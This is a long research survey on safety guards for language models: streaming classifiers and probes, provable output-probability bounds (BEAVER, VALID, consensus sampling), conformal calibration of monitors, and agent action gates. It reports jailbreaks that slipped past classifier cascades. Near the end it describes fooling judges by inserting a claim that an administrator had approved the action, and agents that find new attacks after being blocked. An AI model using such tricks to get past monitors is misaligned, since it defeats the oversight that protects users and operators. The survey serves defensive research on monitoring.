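| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

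The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the last rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 1,700 hours of attacks. A second vulnerability would have raised that rate to 0.010, above the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all the target questions past the cascade. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore did not predict what other attackers could do.

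### Results from later in 2026

The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

Trained classifiers still raise too many false alarms in specialist work, where harmless discussions use the same vocabulary as dangerous ones. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes still relied on a few high-scoring tokens despite the smoothing. They trained a probe to look for evidence in several stretches of the text. With false alarms fixed at 1 percent, this raised the detection rate by 35.55 percent relative to strong earlier streaming probes. The improvement over the earlier Anthropic design was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, where the texts were shorter and the definition of harm looser.

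In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam to detect help with cyberattacks. They divided long sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions it caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while a general-purpose language model given the same task caught 72.7 percent.

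The same probe with the same threshold performed differently on other material. It flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless test sessions but only 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions from another source. It caught 78.7 percent of a public set of single harmful requests. The labels for the main test came from a language model, and chunks without a clear label were not counted.

Alfano and colleagues then replayed recorded attacks that an automated attacker had made against Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. An attack also counted as blocked if the flag came by the end of the answer, although most flags came before the answer began.

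Protection can also be measured by how much effort an attack takes. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the last two, the results give only a minimum for the effort required, since nobody knows how much more searching it would have taken to find one. The tests cover whole products, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from the guards rather than from the models' own training to refuse.

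### Rare errors and costly attacks

The best of these guards rarely interrupt ordinary users, and they make attacks slow and laborious. This protection is valuable because many people who would misuse a model will give up before they find a way through. But automating the search can suddenly reduce the effort an attack takes. Another issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the first fully automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers.

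A single miss refutes a deterministic guarantee. StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 unsafe answers, and red-teamers found at least one serious vulnerability in every version of Anthropic's system.

To prove that a guard never misses, we would need an exact statement of what it must block. Frost's monitor has one, its list of patterns, but a trained classifier has only labeled examples. In most of these projects, other language models supplied many of the labels. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would still reproduce the mistakes in them.

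A low rate of successful attacks does not describe the risk from each attempt, because someone who finds a method that works can reuse and share it, and it may keep working until the developer changes the guard. The final Anthropic system had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but a new attempt's chance of success is not necessarily one in 198,000.

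## Can the probability of a forbidden output be bounded by proof?

Tests of trained guards measure how often the guards failed on the cases tried. Developers can make a stronger kind of claim about a language model because it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability that the model will write that answer. A developer might add up these probabilities for many answers to prove that a certain question leads to an excessive dose at most 5 percent of the time. The answer would still be random, but the 5 percent limit would be proven rather than estimated from a sample that could be unlucky.

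### Searching the tree of answers

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, prove bounds of this kind for one prompt at a time. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. A checker, which can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same text, decides whether a complete answer follows the rule. The BEAVER software then works as follows:

1. It starts with the empty answer, which is unresolved and has probability 1.
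2. It picks the unresolved text with the highest probability.
3. If that text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token, then replaces the text with all its one-token extensions.
4. If the text is a complete answer, the checker passes or fails it.
5. BEAVER repeats steps 2 to 4 until every unresolved text is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until it runs out of budget.

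The lower bound on the probability that the model follows the rule is the total probability of the answers that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that have failed.

Suppose the rule forbids doses above 40 mg. After some searching, "20 mg" (probability 0.45) and "40 mg" (0.25) have passed, and "400 mg" (0.05) has failed. The remaining 0.25 is spread over many unresolved texts, none more probable than 0.05. The probability of an excessive dose is therefore at least 0.05, if none of these texts breaks the rule, and at most 0.30, if all of them do.

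Suppose the most probable unresolved text is "That depends", at 0.04. Extending it moves neither bound, because the probabilities of the extensions add up to the same 0.04. If one extension is a complete answer with probability 0.03, the lower bound rises to 0.73 if the answer passes, and the upper bound falls to 0.92 if it fails. The bounds can only move closer together, so a developer can stop at any point and still have a valid result. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other method that extends one text per model run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than this one.

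Verification takes fewer model runs when a rule is prefix-closed, meaning that once a text breaks the rule, nothing added later can make it comply. In the paper's worked example, a toy model answers a request to list files with a command, and the rule forbids commands containing "rm", which deletes files, or "chmod", which changes permissions. Without early rejection, BEAVER needs eight model runs to show that the model follows the rule with probability between 0.58 and 0.91. If the checker rejects the text as soon as "rm" appears, five runs are enough and the upper bound drops to 0.83. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, *Beaver*, handled only prefix-closed rules. The later version accepts any rule that a program can check on a complete answer.

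### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for three kinds of output: email addresses revealed from a collection of the company Enron's messages, insecure code, and offensive sentence continuations. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that pushed the model to comply. Answers could have at most 16 tokens in the email address task and 32 in the other two.

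BEAVER classifies a prompt as risky if it proves the chance of a violation is above 10 percent, safe if it proves the chance is at most 10 percent, and open otherwise. The dose example would be open. A "safe" prompt may still produce a violation up to one time in ten, which no hospital would accept for overdoses.

For comparison, a second verifier drew random answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also valid, but repeated answers do nothing to tighten them. On offensive text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two verifiers reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many runs.

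The 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger set, so the results also support statistical conclusions about that set. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in the email task are risky for each of the five models. For the least risky model, the lower bound was 27 percent on insecure code and 14 percent on offensive text. These bounds combine a proof about each sampled prompt with statistical inference about the unchecked ones. They also depend on which prompts the set contains. All 10,000 email prompts, for example, varied one invented role, a tool that repairs a damaged database.

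### Why long answers stay unresolved

BEAVER rarely settles everything, even for answers of 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues reran one model, Qwen3-4B, on the insecure-code prompts with smaller and smaller tolerances:

| Tolerance | Model runs per prompt | Average unresolved share | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39% | 100 | 24 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25% | 104 | 53 | 143 |
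| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15% | 108 | 93 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took more than five times as many model runs and cut the unresolved share by less than half. Proving that violations occur less than once in 10,000 answers would require an unresolved share below 0.01 percent. If the trend in the table continued, reaching that level would take about fifteen more tenfold reductions.

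Longer answers make this worse, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token. If a model gave each token of its most probable answer a probability of 0.9, that answer would fall below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens, and BEAVER would stop before reaching its end. The unresolved texts may well be harmless. Wadhwa and colleagues found that BEAVER could seldom prove a prompt safe when the model was going to refuse it, because the refusal could be worded in so many ways, each improbable.

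The earlier *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) made the tree smaller by considering only the most probable tokens at each step, so its results describe a restricted version of the model. BEAVER also drops improbable tokens to save memory, but counts their probability as unresolved, so its bounds still hold for the full model.

BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so a company that can access a model only through its supplier's interface usually can't use it. The experiments cover only sampling at temperature 1. The proof assumes that the checker is correct. For offensive text, the checker was a trained classifier called Detoxify, so the bounds apply to what Detoxify flags, which may differ from what a reader would find offensive. No checker can decide every rule about what a program does, so the code task used a fixed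 list of insecure patterns.

### Proving only that harm is possible

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers only. They use the model's internal activations to steer the search towards branches that look harmful, then add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. If the steering is poor, the search finds less, but the total is still a valid lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer.

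In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of a bomb, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful answers. The guided search proved that the probability of a harmful answer is at least four in ten million. The sampling result shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability is below about 5 percent, which leaves a very wide range of possible values.

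This guided search can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave it and BEAVER the same budget on 50 prompts designed to produce offensive text from one model, the guided search proved 20 of them risky and BEAVER proved 47.

Other work measures rare outputs in similar ways. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) computes a valid lower bound on the probability that a model copies a text almost word for word. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. This estimates the probability of rare harmful outputs from fewer samples, but does not prove a bound on it.

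### A bound for every prompt

A bound that holds for only one prompt gives little protection against an attacker who can write another. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes domain certification, which limits how likely a system is to give off-topic answers whatever the prompt. Its method, VALID, suits assistants with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. It adds a much smaller model, called the guide, which is trained only on text in the permitted domain and does not receive the user's prompt. An attacker may find a prompt that makes the main model explain tax fraud, but that prompt cannot make the explanation more probable under the guide.

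For each request, VALID does the following:

1. The main model, L, writes a complete answer y to the prompt x.
2. VALID computes L(y|x), the probability of this answer under the main model, and G(y), the probability of the same text under the guide.
3. It accepts the answer if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold chosen by the developer.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again. After T failed tries, it declines to answer.

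If M is the resulting system, Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases. If VALID would reject y for this prompt, the system never outputs it. If VALID would accept y, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and T tries can raise the chance of producing y at most T-fold. The resulting bound, T × 2^(kN) × G(y), does not contain x, so the prompt cannot affect it.

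Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and the answer has 20 tokens. If the guide gives an off-topic answer an average probability of 2^−10 per token, the bound is 2^100 × 2^−200, or about 8 × 10^−31. For a medical answer with an average of 2^−4 per token, the bound is 2^20. Because this is above 1, it doesn't restrict the answer, which is the desired result for an on-topic answer.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer-science news and medical questions. With k set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic texts, 95 percent of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10^−10. On the medical task, getting the bound for every off-topic test answer below 10^−5 meant rejecting 15 percent of on-topic answers. The main model scored 73.4 percent on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The score fell to 66.7 percent when correct answers counted only if VALID also accepted them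 under a bound of 10^−5, and to 47.7 percent under a bound of 10^−10.

### What VALID leaves open

The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, but a user can receive the same forbidden content in many wordings. If a trillion answers explain how to commit tax fraud, and each has a bound of 10^−10, the bounds add up to 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the total over all forbidden answers, so they check the largest single bound in a finite collection of off-topic texts. A text outside the collection could have a higher bound.

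Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer from a test set per year. They recommend a bound of about 10^−9. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so that bound is roughly right for any one answer in the set. If the set contains 1,000 answers, the proof would allow up to 1,000 times as many incidents.

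The guide also measures whether an answer fits the topic, not whether it is true. Emde and colleagues expect it to have trouble distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Take 400 mg a day" also looks as medical as "Take 40 mg a day". Since the guide's input doesn't include the question, an answer can pass if it fits the domain but not the conversation. "Once a year" is a normal answer from a tax assistant about filing a return, but the assistant could also give it to someone who asks how often to shower.

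VALID cannot stream an answer, because its test uses the probabilities and length of the whole text. Checking each prefix as it arrives would not enforce the same rule, because the rule is not prefix-closed. An answer can begin with words to which the guide assigns a very low probability and still pass if later words bring the average back under the threshold. The user therefore waits for a complete answer on each try, unless the application runs several tries at once.

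### Spending a budget token by token

VALID borrows from research on copyright, where a company wants to use a capable model without reproducing the books it has memorised. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) gives a provable bound while releasing each token immediately. It pairs the capable model with a safe one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the decoder mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the capable model as it can within a budget that limits how far it moves from the safe one.

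The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i in the mixture and q_i its probability under the safe model. The divergence is zero when the two agree. The divergences at each step add up to the divergence for the whole answer, so a budget of k per token guarantees a total of at most k times the maximum length. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the capable model and the safe one.

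*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves that if the safe model would write a passage with probability e^−S, a total budget of S or more puts no limit on how often the mixed system writes it. He et al. used a budget of 3 per token for up to 200 tokens, which totals 600, while S is about 160 for a typical protected passage of 50 tokens. Vijayavallabh tested 758 protected passages and found that this budget put no limit on how often the mixed system would write any of them.

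Reducing the budget to 0.5 per token gives a total of 100, which caps the typical passage's probability at 0.63. At that budget, language-model judges in Vijayavallabh's main comparison rated the mixed system's answers no better than those of the safe model alone.

### Choosing among complete drafts

Vijayavallabh proposes drawing n complete drafts from the safe model and letting any scoring program choose one. The system can output a forbidden answer only if at least one draft is forbidden, so for any set of forbidden answers, the risk is at most n times the safe model's risk. If the safe model produces a forbidden answer once in a million times, a system that chooses among 64 drafts does so at most 64 times in a million. Unlike VALID's bound, this one covers all forbidden answers together, however many wordings there are. But the answer can never be better than what the safe model can write,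 and the user has to wait for complete drafts.

In a variant suited to streaming, the system draws 64 continuations of ten tokens, releases the one it chooses, and repeats. The factor of 64 applies to every block, so over 20 blocks the bound for the whole answer is 64^20, or about 10^36, times the safe model's probability. This bound can still protect a long passage that the safe model would write with probability 10^−69, but it is useless for an answer that the safe model gives once in a million times. For forbidden words that fit within one block, the factor is only 64, but it multiplies the safe model's probability of producing them given the text already released, which may be much higher than at the start.

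These bounds depend on how often the safe model produces forbidden text, which someone still has to establish. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) reduces this burden by using several models, without needing to know which of them are safe. Its algorithm samples an answer from one model at random, and is likely to accept it only if it is also probable under enough of the others. After R failed rounds, the algorithm declines to answer. For every prompt and every set of unsafe answers, its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where the developer chooses s. If s is 3, R is 10, and the three safest of five models each have a risk of one in a million, the algorithm's risk is at most one in 100,000.

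Consensus sampling also needs complete answers. Even harmless models may assign very different probabilities to the same answer, and the algorithm then often declines to answer. It offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on most of the models, because the safest models then have a high risk too. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes models that appear unsafe for a particular task and proves its own upper bound on the risk.

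| Method | What the proof limits | Prompts covered | When the user can see text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | Total probability of breaking the rule | Each prompt checked | Immediately |
| VALID | Probability of each answer separately | All | After the whole answer |
| Anchored decoding | Divergence from a safe model | All | After each token |
| Choosing among drafts | Total risk, as a multiple of a safe model's | All | After whole drafts |
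| Choosing block by block | The same, with a larger multiple for each block | All | After each block |
| Consensus sampling | Total risk, as a multiple of the safest models' | All | After the whole answer |

BEAVER adds no delay because it runs before deployment. It takes about two minutes per prompt on the longer tasks, so it can't check a new question while the user waits.

### The answer one user receives

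Even a proved bound on the whole answer can mislead a user, because the risk changes as the text appears. Suppose at most one answer in 10,000 states an excessive dose, and one in 1,000 begins "Take 400". If all the excessive doses follow that beginning, a user who has just read those words faces up to a 10 percent chance that the dose is excessive, even though the bound still holds.

Wadhwa and colleagues observed a similar effect in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled 50 pieces of reasoning from a DeepSeek model for each of ten coding prompts, then ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow. Nine of the ten prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others.

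Repeated requests also raise the risk. If the true chance of a forbidden answer is one in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 independent requests has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. Bounds on single answers weaken further when a user assembles forbidden text from several answers. Vijayavallabh calculates that with 64 drafts per answer, the proof limits piecewise copying of a typical 50-token passage for only 38 requests. Using up that allowance would require a scoring program rigged to help the user, which the proof cannot rule out.

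## What does a statistically calibrated monitor guarantee?

BEAVER's bounds require the model's token probabilities and are often too wide to be useful for long answers. A company that has only a guard's score for each answer can still keep errors below a stated rate by using labelled examples to choose the score at which the guard intervenes.

### Turning a score into an alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a simple monitor of this kind. While an answer is being generated, a guard repeatedly scores the safety of the text so far between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The application can then stop the answer or ask a person to review it.

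To choose the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set of complete answers labelled harmless or harmful. If the aim is to limit false alarms, the developer uses only the harmless answers and records the lowest score each one reached at any point. A threshold above that score would have caused a false alarm for that answer.

The formula comes from conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name. With n harmless examples, the developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

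n/(n+1) × (observed false-alarm rate) + 1/(n+1) ≤ target

With 99 examples and a target of 5 percent, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms on those examples, because k false alarms give a bound of (k + 1)/100. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 examples, even if none of them causes a false alarm, because the bound for n examples is never below 1/(n + 1).

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration answers and the next answer were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose we could see the next harmless answer along with the 99 calibration answers, and chose the highest threshold that causes at most five false alarms among all 100. The next answer is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of causing a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The formula's threshold is never higher than this one, because the extra 1/(n+1) counts the next answer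 as a false alarm. A lower threshold cannot cause more alarms, so the 5 percent limit still holds.

This argument does not require the score to be accurate. A monitor with a random score would meet the same 5 percent limit, but it would catch only about 5 percent of harmful answers.

### On average or with high confidence

The 5 percent limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but the developer has only one. With 99 independent examples, no tied scores and four false alarms allowed, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5 percent for about 44 percent of calibration sets and exceeds 8 percent for about 9 percent of them.

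Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter procedure, which keeps the actual false-alarm rate within the target for all but a small share of calibration sets, such as 5 percent. It calculates an upper confidence limit on that rate at each threshold, then picks the highest threshold whose limit is within the target. With 99 examples and a 5 percent target, an exact binomial calculation at 95 percent confidence allows one false alarm instead of four.

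The stricter promise also needs more data. These are the smallest calibration sets that can support each target, assuming no errors at all:

| Target error rate | Bound on average | Bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 examples | 59 examples |
| 1% | 99 examples | 299 examples |
| 0.1% | 999 examples | 2,995 examples |

### False alarms and misses

A hospital that fears overdoses needs a limit on misses more than a limit on false alarms. The same formula provides that limit if the developer calibrates on harmful answers and picks the lowest threshold that keeps misses within the target. The numbers in the table then refer to harmful answers, which may be hard to collect. Limiting misses to 0.1 percent on average would require at least 999 realistic examples of excessive doses.

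Limiting a monitor's misses does not limit its false alarms, or vice versa. When Schirmer and colleagues calibrated for misses, the miss rate stayed within its target, but strict targets led to many false alarms.

The limit applies only to harmful answers. If one answer in 100 states an excessive dose and the monitor misses 5 percent of those, one in 2,000 of all answers contains an excessive dose that the monitor misses.

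For streamed text, a more serious problem is that an alarm on the last word still counts as a detection. The limit on misses therefore protects the reader only if the application holds the whole answer until the monitor has checked it. A developer who wants to release text sentence by sentence could label the sentence where the harm begins in each calibration answer, and count an alarm as a miss if it comes after the application releases that sentence. The same formula would then limit harmful releases, though it would probably also cause more false alarms.

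### Looking at the same text many times

If a developer instead calibrates a guard on single sentences so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, a harmless answer with 24 sentences gives it 24 chances to be wrong. If the errors were independent, the guard would interrupt 21 percent of such answers. Scores for successive prefixes are usually similar, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

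Statisticians call this problem peeking at the data. In a simulation reported in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), testing at five points raised a nominal 5 percent error rate to 16.5 percent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports an error rate of 37.6 percent in a simulation with 100 looks at the data.

Schirmer and colleagues' threshold avoids the problem because they calibrate it on the lowest score in each whole answer, which already takes every look into account. Another solution is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose error bound holds at every moment, however often anyone checks it. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, build one to detect when an AI agent's work is going to fail. For a streamed answer, the equivalent is

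M = (probability of the scores so far if the answer is harmful) / (probability of the scores so far if it is harmless)

Suppose a guard marks 10 percent of sentences in harmless answers as suspicious and 50 percent in harmful ones, independently of each other, and marks the rest as fine. The monitor's score M starts at 1. A suspicious sentence multiplies it by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a fine one by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Two suspicious sentences at the start bring M to 25 and set off the alarm. If a fine sentence comes between them, M reaches only 13.9 and the answer continues.

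In a harmless answer, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, which is 1, so M does not grow on average. This is still true if M is frozen once it reaches 20. If M reached 20 in more than 5 percent of harmless answers, those answers alone would bring its average above 1, which is impossible. M therefore reaches 20 in at most 5 percent of harmless answers. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds for answers of any length.

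E-processes kept the false alarm rate to 3.1 percent in the first simulation and about 2 percent in the second. These rates are well below 5 percent partly because the bound also covers monitoring that never ends. If monitoring has a fixed maximum length, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use a lower threshold, which allows earlier alarms.

Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the two probabilities in M from labelled examples, and errors in the estimates can break the guarantee. Their main method therefore sets the alarm threshold using the highest value of M reached in each successful run of a calibration set. If the set is too small for the chosen limit on false alarms, the method never raises an alarm, so it meets the limit but detects nothing.

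### Comparing the methods

Schirmer and colleagues compared their simple thresholds with two versions of E-valuator. In one test, the monitors used scores from a model trained to judge each step to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The version of E-valuator that relies directly on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5 and 10 percent on solutions from a Mistral model. All the other methods kept false alarms within their limits. The calibrated version of E-valuator caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter simple threshold.

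The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through the solution. This average covers only the wrong solutions each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late can look slower than one that misses them.

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite. On the same math problems, but with different models, E-valuator stopped failing solutions after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. On factual questions with a 40 percent limit on false alarms, it caught 78 percent of failures, while a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught 36 percent. A simple threshold does not take into account the score's history, which may matter more for some scores than for others. Neither method is clearly better in general.

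The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm when they used scores from the Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained on that collection. They caught less than 80 percent on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, using scores from the general-purpose guard Llama Guard.

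Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that the writing model already produces, the lowest probability it gave to any token in a step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30 percent, monitors using this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, while those using the trained judge caught more than 90 percent. Calibration controls how often a monitor interrupts good answers, but it cannot add information that the signal lacks.

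### Rewriting one claim at a time

A monitor can also try to repair an answer instead of stopping it. C-SafeGen, which its developers presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, combines this approach with a statistical certificate. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, describe how it writes an answer:

1. The model writes until it reaches the likely end of a claim, such as a full stop or a new line.
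2. A guard scores the answer so far.
3. If the guard accepts it, the model continues with the next claim. Otherwise, the software deletes the latest claim and the model writes another.
4. If the model keeps failing at the same point, the software randomly disturbs the model's stored calculations to produce a different continuation.

The software never undoes a claim the guard has accepted, so an application could release each claim once the guard accepts it. The fastest version wrote an answer in less than 5 seconds, while generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

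Kang and colleagues state that, without the random disturbance, the method produces acceptable answers with the same relative probabilities as writing whole answers and discarding the unacceptable ones. This is not true in general, because an accepted opening stays just as common even if the guard rejects nearly every continuation. Constrained decoding distorts a model's output probabilities for the same reason.

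The certificate does not depend on that statement. It is an upper limit equal to the average risk score on a calibration set plus a margin for sampling error, and it holds with a chosen confidence. In tests, the average risk stayed below the 0.10 target at every setting that Kang and colleagues certified.

The certificate limits only the average risk score over many requests, and that score is the guard's estimate of the probability of harm. In the experiments, the same guard also determined which claims were accepted. If the guard rates "Take 400 mg a day" as safe, the software keeps the sentence, which then counts as almost riskless under the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of the guard and that new kinds of request may invalidate it.

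### When the traffic changes

Exchangeability is hard to justify for a product in use. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers, the sources a system searches change, and companies update their models.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows that if a threshold keeps the average error below α on the original distribution, its average error on a new distribution is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0.1, a limit of 5 percent becomes 15 percent. Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new traffic removes the extra term.

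A monitor can also meet an overall limit while having a much higher miss rate for one group. Suppose the limit allows a monitor to miss 5 percent of excessive doses, and one in ten of those doses is for a child. The monitor still meets the limit if it misses half of the children's overdoses and none of the adults'. A hospital can calibrate separately for children, but it then needs enough examples of children's overdoses.

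*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested what happens when a developer calibrates a confidence threshold on one dataset and uses it on another. The system answered questions or found names in text, and withheld low-confidence answers. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of 16 cases, although it worked well when the data changed gradually.

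These tasks were difficult for the models, which made errors on at least 40 percent of the new data. If a model's error rate is μ and at most a share α of released answers may be wrong, then the system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all answers. This minimum assumes that it withholds only wrong ones. With a 24 percent error rate and a 10 percent target, the minimum is 15.6 percent, however good the calibration.

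A monitor based on e-processes met the target in all 16 cases by withholding answers whenever it could not certify them. But it had to receive the correct result for every request, including those whose answers it withheld. Kotte proves that feedback on released answers alone cannot support such a guarantee when the data may change in any way. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi (2026) distinguishes methods that control only a long-run average, which allows a bad week if later weeks offset it, from those that aim for a bound valid at every moment.

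Developers can monitor a guard's scores for changes, but a change shows only that the old guarantee may no longer apply. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector on four classifiers. It correctly detected an artificial change in 86.8 percent of runs, and with a window of 100 prompts it took about 40 prompts on average. The changes were fairly obvious, because the earlier prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful. On more varied everyday traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the detector.

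Leong also tried to repair the calibration without new labels, by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the calculation detected no useful resemblance and gave every example the same minimum weight, with no warning that the repair had failed. Xie suggests that developers may have to suspend the old guarantee and build a new one after a change is detected.

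### Certificates that block everything

Even when the traffic stays the same, meeting a limit on misses can require blocking too many permitted actions to be practical. Ray found that when a gate on an agent's actions depends on a fallible judge, the information available about an action determines the minimum share of permitted actions the gate must block to reach a given miss rate. No choice of threshold or combination of judges can lower that minimum with the same information, so the only way to reduce both errors is to give the gate better information.

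Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short task descriptions, 35 of which were violations. With the limit on misses set at 5 percent, the calibrated gate blocked everything, whichever judge it used, because the calibration set was too small. Ray used half of the data for calibration, so the set contained at most 18 violations. Even with no misses, the formula then gives at least 1/19, or 5.3 percent. No threshold can meet the 5 percent limit, so conformal risk control falls back on its most cautious setting.

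With a 10 percent limit, the gate using Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of permitted actions. A buyer who sees only the certified miss rate cannot tell a useful gate from one that blocks everything.

Long tasks make the requirement stricter. To limit the chance of any violation in a 20-action task to 5 percent, a developer can divide the 5 percent by 20 and limit misses to 0.25 percent per action. Calibrating to that limit takes at least 399 violations. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by 20, so 19 tasks could be enough, but those tasks then have to resemble future tasks from beginning to end.

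### When blocking changes the next request

A calibration set usually records what people or agents did when nobody blocked them. Once the monitor starts blocking, a user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and each attempt is another chance to get past the monitor.

Ray proves that we cannot determine how much this matters from records of a system without a gate. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them but differently after a block, when one stops and the other sometimes attempts a new violation. Without a gate, their records are the same, so no one can tell from them which agent will need more blocking. To find out, the developer has to run the agent with the gate in place.

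When Ray did this, a gate using a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 tasks. It blocked 78 percent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A gate with a larger judge blocked only 12 percent of actions, but attacks still succeeded 30 times, and that reduction could be due to chance.

Ray also ran 389 of the tasks with and without each gate. The first gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. For the second gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the new successes to the agent changing its behaviour after a block. Counting only how many of the original attacks a gate stopped would have missed these new successes.

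### When someone attacks the score

An attacker looks for harmful cases that get high safety scores, so attacks are not exchangeable with ordinary harmful examples. Ray added 16 tokens to the text that the judges read, stating that an administrator had already approved the action, and left the action itself unchanged. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

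Calibrating a monitor on attacks helps only against similar attacks. Kang and colleagues added attack text to their test requests, but they optimised it against the writing model alone, not the complete system with its guard. Their certificate does not cover an attacker who studies the guard and adapts.

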